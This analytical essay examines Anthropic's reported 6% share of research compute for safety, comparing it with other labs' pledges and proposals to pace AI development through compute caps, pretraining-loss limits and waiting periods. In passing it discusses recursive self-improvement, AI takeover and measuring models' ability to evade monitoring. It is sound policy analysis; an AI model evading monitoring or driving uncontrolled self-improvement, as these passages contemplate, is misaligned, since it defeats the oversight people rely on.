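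In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion of the announcement, backslashN (2026) writes that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, who replied there, had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain the Opus 4 models, and he now thinks some Opus models took less than a third of that. He also points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, not all of them, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

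If chips run at 40% of their stated speed during training, 10^26 operations would take about 35 million H100-hours with 8-bit arithmetic, or 70 million with slower 16-bit arithmetic. A fleet of one million H100-equivalents supplies 168 million H100-hours a week. On these assumptions, Anthropic could have trained one of these models with about a fifth to two fifths of one week's compute.

If the training that produces a finished model takes so little compute, most of a large lab's research compute must go to other things, such as experiments, unsuccessful training runs, preparing data and running AI agents for its own staff. Labs also need chips to discover better algorithms, which explains how Kaplan could play down training compute and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The total that Anthropic chose as the denominator of its safety share is therefore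 more relevant to its pace of development than the size of its largest training run, which outsiders have spent more effort trying to estimate.

The small size of these runs also makes a weekly safety share somewhat more trustworthy. If Anthropic spread such a run over ten weeks, it would take 2% to 4% of the fleet's hours each week, so starting or stopping it would barely move the safety share. A much larger run could still distort the figure.

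*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 60 units of compute to train today would take 10 units in a year and fewer than 2 in two years. A lab could therefore hold its research compute at 100 units, keep its safety share at 6% and still train a much better model each year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. A large part of the measured gain may also come from a few changes that help more as training compute grows. If so, algorithmic progress depends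 partly on growth in compute, and it would slow at a lab that stopped adding compute.

METR's doubling implies that software progress has sped up by more than a factor of two, if training compute is still growing at its old rate. Cotra treats a model's capabilities as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, so their product grows 24-fold. To double the pace, a lab has to fit two years' growth into one, so the product has to grow 576-fold (24 × 24). If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 144-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 2.8 times the old rate, within Cotra's own range of 2.5 to 3.

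Cotra then estimates how much more productive the researchers must have become. In her simple model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so if that compute grows no faster than before, productivity must rise by a factor of 2.8 squared, or nearly eight. She thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. If research compute had instead risen in step with productivity, as Tadepalli expects, a 2.8-fold increase would have been enough.

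Other evidence doesn't settle which estimate is closer. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's figure, but people are not very good at judging their own productivity. Kwa (2026), whose colleagues at METR do not all agree with him, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code was as good as the old. That is compatible with both a threefold and a tenfold increase. Regular totals for research compute would narrow the range considerably and help outsiders judge how much of the work of developing new models AI has already taken over.

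## What the metric shows about a lab's priorities

Someone who reads that Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research compute to safety may well conclude that safety was not much of a priority there. That conclusion needs several premises besides the number:

1. A share of 6% is low by some reasonable standard.
2. Safety research needs about as much compute as capabilities research for the same effort.
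3. Safety researchers could have made good use of more compute, and the company gave it to somebody else.
4. The figure includes most of what the company spends or gives up for safety.
5. The measured week represents the company's longer-term intentions.

The most important premise is that safety researchers have unmet demand for compute. A lab might report a small share even if it meets all their reasonable requests, but refusing them compute they could use well shows a preference, whatever the lab's percentage.

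### Standards for comparison

OpenAI set the best-known standard in July 2023. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The compute was meant for a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

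Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders had to rely on these accounts because OpenAI had not published how much compute the team used. Regularly publishing even a rough estimate of the share of compute spent on safety would probably have exposed the problem much earlier.

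The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose a lab sets aside a fifth of its chips and its total compute then triples every year. Those chips make up 6.7% of the total in the second year, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. (The fall would be slower at first if "secured" included chips on order.) In July 2026, at the start of the pledge's fourth year, Anthropic's 6% for safety research came to roughly 3% to 4% of all its compute, if research used between half and 70% of the total. On these assumptions, that was a larger share than OpenAI's pledge would have provided by then, even if OpenAI had kept it.

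In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This standard counts money instead of chip-hours, so it includes salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research. If compute takes half of a lab's research budget and safety gets 6% of that compute, the lab would have to spend about 61% of the other half on safety to reach a third overall. If compute takes more than about 71% of the budget, the lab can't reach a third even if it spends everything else on safety. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that labs spend more on research compute than on staff, so Anthropic probably fell well short of this standard in July, although counting mixed work and misuse filters would narrow the gap. The standard was a recommendation for the field and did not bind any lab.

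A more recent proposal would tie the standard to model capability. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) calls for labs to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% is based on nuclear power plants, where lower-bound estimates often put safety at 20% to 30% of capital costs. But much of that spending goes on physical protection. The closest equivalents at an AI lab are misuse filters and agent monitoring, so a fair comparison would use a much broader measure than Anthropic's. ptd admits that 25% is "obviously" not enough and chose it partly because labs might agree to it.

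Gan's model of a lab starts with 50% of compute going to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers, which Gan treats as full-speed development. Safety's share of research compute is 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%, which is 1.5 times Anthropic's share. These figures are assumptions based on an example from the AI Futures Project, so they reflect only what outside analysts consider a plausible starting point.

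Anthropic's 6% is therefore low by most of the standards people have proposed. But none of those standards is based on evidence about how much compute safety research can put to good use, which someone would need to know to call the figure too low.

### People, chips and training runs

A lab can give safety a large part of its staff and a small part of its compute. If a lab has 250 safety researchers and 750 capabilities researchers, and each safety researcher uses a fifth as much compute as a capabilities researcher, safety's share of compute is 250 ÷ (250 + 750 × 5), or 6.25%. A second lab of the same size, where every researcher used the same amount of compute, would have a 6% share with only 60 safety researchers. The two labs would publish about the same number, though most people would say they had very different priorities.

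The first lab is plausible. Much safety work needs skilled people and access to the newest model more than it needs chips, which is consistent with the caution IT之家 reports from Anthropic. A large training run can also lower safety's share of compute further, even if safety researchers keep all the chips they had.

A falling safety share is still some reason for concern if new models bring new problems, even when the absolute amount of safety compute is steady. If a lab trains a much more capable model and keeps its safety compute constant, its safety researchers have a harder system to understand and no more chips to study it with. Gan's model goes further, making the growth of safety knowledge depend on safety's share of compute and not on the amount. That is probably too strict, because a method for detecting deception doesn't stop working when another team starts a training run.

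### Whether safety research is short of compute

The argument that safety research needs few chips has become weaker as AI systems have learned to do some of the work that once depended on people, since those systems need chips to run. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that an automated search for jailbreaks could match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them, but it met that goal almost three months ahead of its target date.

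That does not necessarily make chips scarce. Anthropic's agents used only about $18,000 of compute in their experiment on weak supervisors of stronger models. You estimates that Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so the experiment used about 14 seconds of that spending. A thousand such experiments a year would cost less than 0.05% of the total.

The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If safety researchers have to test their methods on models of that size, they will need much more compute. Ten training runs of 10^26 operations each would take about 4% to 8% of a year's compute on a fleet of a million H100-equivalents. That is one to two times as much as all of Anthropic's safety research used in July. The stricter accounting rules would count such runs as capabilities research, though, so the safety share might not rise.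 Whether compute limits safety research therefore depends largely on how much of the work researchers can do on small models.

The other evidence from 2026 is indirect. In its stock-market filing, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and acknowledges that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Safety teams were therefore competing for scarce compute. However, METR found no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments at Anthropic over the following 12 months, although that finding was about research in general. Gan also calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than paying customers. Such a lab could double its safety research without taking compute from those customers.

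Economic models can show what might be at stake, but not whether the shortage exists. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan is clear that such numbers follow from the judgements about risk built into the model. A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain, which seems right.

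Safety research can probably use much more compute than it could in 2023, and Anthropic probably had some to give. Leike and Kahn supplied evidence that OpenAI denied its safety researchers compute, but there is no comparable evidence about Anthropic. A lab could address the question directly by publishing how much compute its safety teams requested and received. A low share would mostly reflect what the teams wanted if they asked for 7 units and got 6, but what the company wanted if they asked for 20 and got 6.

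### Costs that the share leaves out

Misuse filters are the most obvious omission, since they run on the same chips and Anthropic explicitly excludes them. The compute they need depends heavily on their design. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* described filters that added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve a model. In January 2026, its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a roughly fortyfold reduction in compute compared with a baseline design. It uses lightweight classifiers to screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more compute.

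Larsen and Dean assume that filters use close to the older amount of compute. In their imaginary lab, filters use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, and this ratio stays the same when compute moves from research to customers. Including the filters would raise that lab's safety share from 5.9% to nearly 12% if they used 23.7% as much compute as serving does, but only to about 6.1% if they used 1%. If Anthropic's filters now use that little, leaving them out is less unfair to the company than it first appears.

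Filters also burden customers in ways that no compute figure includes. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" was once enough to trigger a downgrade. Anthropic later fixed that example. It had made the filters strict because Fable 5 is based on Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company decided in April not to release it to the general public. Holding back a finished model can cost a company a great deal of revenue without changing the safety share.

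The largest sacrifices of this kind came after the July measurement. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had gone public eleven days earlier. Amodei says the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

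The company also moved people. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that more than 100 technical staff had switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If Anthropic repeated the July measurement, a higher safety share would not by itself show that compute had followed these staff, because pretraining was also delayed. If the chips reserved for the training run went to customers instead, the safety share would rise even if nobody had changed jobs. Separating the two effects would require the amount of safety compute as well as the percentage.

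### Safety now or safety later

Data from a week in July could also mislead because a lab may intend to do most of its safety work later. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's behaviour reveals a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. On this reading, a low share in 2026 reflects when the company plans to do its safety work and is compatible with great concern about safety.

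CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed, partly because the current situation suggests Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use. The six-week delay, announced the day after CA23's post, was longer than that. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down even when doing so puts it at a real disadvantage, though a delay in which smaller-scale research continues is much less than the pause CA23 describes.

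Gan's results give a more general reason to worry about postponing safety work. Safety knowledge that a lab gains early reduces the danger from every later model, so in his model safety compute should be highest, relative to the compute that customers get, near the start. This result may not hold if safety research quickly becomes more productive. Amodei's September argument for slowing down now rather than in 2023 implies that something like this has happened. If he is right, a low share was sensible in 2023 but harder to justify in July 2026, when the informative models already existed.

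### Reactions to the figure

People arguing publicly about Anthropic's priorities have cited many facts besides the 6%. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of nine complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies. The list includes deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy internal use of compute to speed up AI research, and the finding that Claude leads 26% of development work. Calvin cited the 26% figure, the most alarming number in Anthropic's September post, but left out the safety share, which bears directly on his complaint about internal compute.

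Amodei's reply didn't rely on the share either. He called the compute deals and internal spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended Anthropic by listing choices that had cost it money, including support for California's SB 53, strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them, and he judges Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The exchange suggests that neither side thought the division of compute was its best evidence, which is understandable in Amodei's case because 6% would be hard to present as a sacrifice.

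Some readers responded more warmly to the November measures. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, stressed that Anthropic was taking several costly actions besides the delay, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. That move might barely show up in the compute figures.

Some press coverage misstated what the number measures. In *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, a report on a Ukrainian technology site, Сизов (2026) writes that Anthropic uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. This turns two separate percentages into a range, replaces research compute with all compute, and describes safety research as monitoring, which Anthropic reports under a different measurement. Readers would think the share of Anthropic's total compute devoted to safety was perhaps two or three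 times as large as it was.

### The pressure to relabel

Mistakes like that one give a lab a reason to choose generous definitions, because people repeat the percentage more often than the rules behind it. The lab also has a strong financial incentive to choose them. Raising the safety share from 6% to 10% by moving compute would take 4% of Anthropic's research compute away from other work. If research accounts for 50% to 70% of spending at the recent annual rate of $40 billion, that compute is worth about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a year. Reclassifying the same amount of mixed work as safety would cost almost nothing.

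A lab can reframe its research without lying, because a study of why models ignore instructions can accurately be called either reliability work or alignment work. Westover and Sheffield were thinking of compute limits when they guarded against such reframing, but a published percentage gives labs a weaker incentive to do the same thing even without a limit.

Anthropic excluded all mixed work in July, so it could later adopt a broader rule, present it as a correction and report a much higher share. A lab could also raise its number without doing more useful safety work, either by giving safety teams chips they don't need or by calling some of its capabilities research product development, which removes it from the denominator. An auditor could catch the false label fairly easily, but wasted compute is harder to detect because the jobs do belong to a safety team, and someone would have to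 judge whether the experiments were worth running.

Publishing the metric also puts some pressure on a lab to disclose less. Anthropic released a low figure, 6%, under a strict definition. Its competitors have not published a comparable one, so Anthropic is the only lab that critics can fault for its figure. A company in that position may make its next report vaguer. The pressure would ease if several labs published under the same rules at the same time, since a lab that left out its figure would then have to explain why.

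## Using the metric to limit the pace of development

A published share becomes a limit when a lab promises, or a law requires the lab, to keep it above or below a certain number. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's September post discussed setting such limits by reserving compute for safety work and by limiting the share available to AI research agents. Anthropic offered both as examples, and it set no ceiling on its total computing capacity. None of the commitments it has made since July fixes a share of compute. They cover embedded evaluators, a delayed training run and a short waiting period for new models.

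### Reserving compute for safety or rationing it to agents

Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety work protects safety researchers when other teams want their chips, but it does little to slow those teams down. Under Tadepalli's formula, software progress would continue at about 90% of its former rate even if a lab raised its safety share from 6% to 25% entirely at the expense of other research. Once the lab's research compute had grown by a quarter, the other teams would have as many chips as before.

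The lab might also take the extra compute from its customers. Gan finds that this doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking compute from capabilities research delays them. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow but also means living longer with each level of risk. In his baseline case, taking compute only from customers brings the probability of catastrophe within one percentage point of the lowest achieved by any tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. This is a reasonable argument for the milder measure. But the model limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed, so the result may not apply to a much longer slowdown.

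A limit on the compute used by AI research agents would target recursive self-improvement more directly. If EconoTimes is right, agents used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in July, and the company could promise to keep that share below, say, 15%. Human researchers could still use the rest however they liked.

This limit would be hard to define. If it covered only the chips that run the agents, an agent could stay within it while launching experiments that used many times its own compute. If it covered the experiments too, a person could launch them for the agent so that they didn't count toward the total. Agents also get more done per chip-hour as they improve, so a fixed share would produce more research each year. And a limit on all agents would hold back automated safety research, such as Anthropic's search for jailbreaks. A lab could exempt that work, but it would then have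 to decide which agents were doing safety research.

### Moving compute away from capabilities research

The AI Futures Project proposes to restrict capabilities research itself. Larsen and Dean want companies to begin with verified disclosures and then move compute to other uses, mainly safety research and serving customers. They put disclosure first because it would let competitors and the public believe a company that said it was slowing down, and other companies might then slow down too. Later regulation would also be faster to write if companies had already tested the process.

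Their imaginary lab divides its compute as follows before and after the change. (The published percentages add up to 98% before the change and 99% after it.)

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Misuse filters | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute goes to customers, so the lab can earn money from chips it takes out of research. If all the other research is safety research, the safety share of research compute rises from 5.9% to 37%, a much larger increase than any lab could achieve by relabelling a few projects.

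Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability in which better AI systems build still better ones. The cap is a little stricter than their example, in which capabilities compute, including compute for customer conversations that the lab trains on, falls from 66% to 20%.

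Any such estimate depends on how much a cut in compute slows research and how soon the explosion would otherwise happen. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of both. A fall from 66% to 15% removes 77% of capabilities compute. If the lab's research labour stays the same, software progress continues at 51% of its former rate. If nearly all the labour consists of AI systems running on those same chips, labour falls too, and progress continues at only 23%. At those rates, a cap would delay the explosion by a year if it would otherwise have happened between about four months and a year after the cap began. This calculation is much simpler than a proper forecast, but it suggests that the one-year estimate is most plausible if the explosion is close.

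The calculation also leaves out growth in the lab's total compute. A percentage cap gets looser every time the lab adds chips. Once total compute has grown 4.4-fold, 15% of it is as much as 66% was at the start. Growth that large takes 13 to 19 months if compute grows between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year. To keep the limit tight, a regulator would have to lower the percentage regularly or set the limit in H100-equivalent hours. An H100-hour limit would require auditors to know the lab's total compute, even if the public did not.

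Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They suggest Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own proposal for an international effort, or Plan S, an international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

An earlier version of the idea used minimums instead of a cap. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that US companies could be required to give at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else, a third of what the later cap allows. Setting the minimum for customers at 100% would amount to a temporary pause. They also wanted the government to measure what the models could do and adjust the minimums accordingly.

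IFP, an American think tank, prefers a conditional rule. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Only companies that crossed the threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers and building applications, or towards research that made further automation safer. Such a rule places no burden on companies while the danger is low, which makes it easier to accept. But somebody has to notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold. This may be the harder part, because METR and Anthropic could not agree in 2026 on how to describe an acceleration that was already under way.

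### Why delaying training runs may not be enough

A government could more simply forbid large training runs for a while, since a large run is easier to recognise than a thousand small experiments. Lifland objects that researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay but wouldn't use them yet. He calls this accumulated progress a "software overhang". When training resumed, the lab could apply all of it at once, and capabilities might jump. In the meantime, the algorithms could leak to other companies, or China could steal them.

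Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, after a one-year ban on training with no limit on research, the first new model would be as good as one trained by the old methods with six times the compute. If a cap had instead halved the rate of software progress for that year, the gain would be about 2.5-fold. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining has the same problem to a lesser degree, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. At the sixfold rate, Anthropic's methods would be about 23% more efficient when training began than when the delay started.

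Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concede in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a compute cap also has an overhang. A company could move its chips back to capabilities research, and progress would spike. This seems less dangerous than a store of unused algorithms, because the company would still have to run the experiments and make the discoveries. Other people would have at least a little time to react, especially if the company published its allocation every two weeks.

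Larsen and colleagues don't think an overhang is a decisive objection to any slowdown. An overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time beforehand, and a government might avoid the burst of progress altogether by lifting the limits gradually or never lifting them.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November, Pachocki proposed limiting what models achieve instead of the compute that goes into them. His measure is pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text (perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale). Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

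The main attraction of this idea is that better algorithms can't get around a loss limit as they can a compute cap. A lab that learns to train the same model with a sixth of the chips still reaches the loss limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment to this effect from Tenobrus, whom he identifies with METR. Tenobrus doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

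Pachocki himself named four difficulties: labs' losses are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, loss doesn't reflect improvements made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss was an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, he had three objections:

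- **Loss misses reinforcement learning.** Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against o3's 149.
- **Labs can move the number.** The way a lab sets up its training, or formats the text it tests on, changes the measured loss.
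- **A limit could make development more dangerous.** Labs that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's concern that labs could spend the time finding better ways to train models, which is the same overhang Lifland describes.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a lab could manipulate the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but would find it harder to judge a lab that changed how its models divide text into tokens, or that trained them to predict several tokens at once, since either change might have an honest purpose. Larsen and colleagues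 also think it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a loss limit, preferably with a separate limit on progress in algorithms.

Kaplan instead proposes using several measures together. oaoage lists a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. It also reports that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Knowing how much compute goes to research would help measure the speedup, because without that figure nobody can separate AI's contribution from the effect of additional chips.

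A lab under both a loss limit and a compute cap would also have fewer ways to keep advancing than a lab under only one. A loss limit doesn't restrict reinforcement learning, but the chips used for it count towards a compute cap. More efficient pretraining lets a lab make more progress under a compute cap, but it also makes the lab reach its loss limit sooner.

### The waiting period in Amodei's second essay

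Amodei took a different approach on 30 November in his second essay on pacing, which outlines federal legislation based on five principles. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing the frontier of AI. He still considers stopping development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

Under the proposed speed limit, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it for research to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

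Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the capability level that worries him. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. On the same assumption, Amodei's legal version would add between 12 and 18 months, comparable to the delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap. These totals overstate the delay if the lab keeps working with its previous model during each wait, which the rule allows. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

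Checking compliance with a waiting period requires much the same records as checking compliance with a compute cap. Lifland notes that an auditor would have to account for all of the lab's compute to confirm that none of it ran the restricted model for AI research. Larsen and Dean argue more generally that any real slowdown must either reduce an input to AI development or make the lab use its inputs less efficiently. A company could evade either kind of rule by breaking it on unmonitored compute, so verified compute figures would be useful even to a government that never limited compute.

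### Objections to a compute cap

The most serious technical objection to a cap is that better algorithms would let a lab do more with the compute it still had. A cap would also slow the search for those algorithms, since researchers need chips to test them, but people disagree about how much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* analyzes one economic model in which research compute is fixed and the supply of AI researchers is unlimited. Progress speeds up to a maximum of about 30 times the current pace. In the model, that maximum is proportional to research compute, so cutting capabilities compute from 66% of the total to 15% would lower it to about seven times.

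A sevenfold acceleration would hardly be a slowdown, but AI researchers need chips to run, so no lab can have an unlimited number of them. If the cap counts those chips, it limits how many AI researchers a lab can run as well as their experiments. Tadepalli also finds that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, which, as he argues, is a reason to restrict that compute.

A capped lab would also move its remaining compute to whatever gave the largest improvement. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training methods differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, and that training models to reason probably adds more than most. The lab would therefore cut its least productive experiments first, and progress would fall by a smaller proportion than compute. The sensible response is to measure the models' capabilities as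 well and tighten the cap if capabilities keep rising too fast, as Lifland and colleagues proposed for their minimums.

Another objection is that labs outside the cap would gain. If an American lab with a three-month lead adopted the cap alone and slowed to half speed, a rival at full speed would catch up in six months. Selling more compute to customers would offset some of the lost revenue but wouldn't preserve the lead. The objection is strong against a cap at a single company but much weaker against one that covers every American frontier lab.

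A national cap would still not apply to China. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This argument is persuasive while Chinese labs are behind, but it doesn't cover what would happen after they caught up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He asks Congress to pass three measures to restrain China, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

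The most direct objection to the metric is that a lab could stay under the cap on paper by relabelling its capabilities work as safety research or customer service. Westover and Sheffield designed their broad definition of capabilities to prevent this, and Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a lab that exploited all of it could use 21% for capabilities under a 15% cap. By Tadepalli's formula, with labour unchanged, its software would then progress at 60% of the uncapped rate instead of 51%. Cheating on this scale would weaken the cap considerably, but the cap would still slow progress. Without a competent audit, there would be no reason to expect the error to stay so small.

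### US bills in December 2026

No federal law required any of these limits when Kaplan published his reply. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the AI policy publication Transformer released the same day, described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which Congress had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

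The proposals differ in how far they could slow development. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which could delay public access without limiting what the company did internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a rule on pace because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, who would be well placed to check compute records if the law gave them access.

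None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei doesn't want any federal bill to override them either, and he thinks such a bill should mainly set a floor for safety regulation. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the date Larsen and Dean chose for their cap, those measures would begin in about July 2028. A cap in January 2027 would therefore have to be voluntary, and at the beginning of December no frontier lab had announced one.
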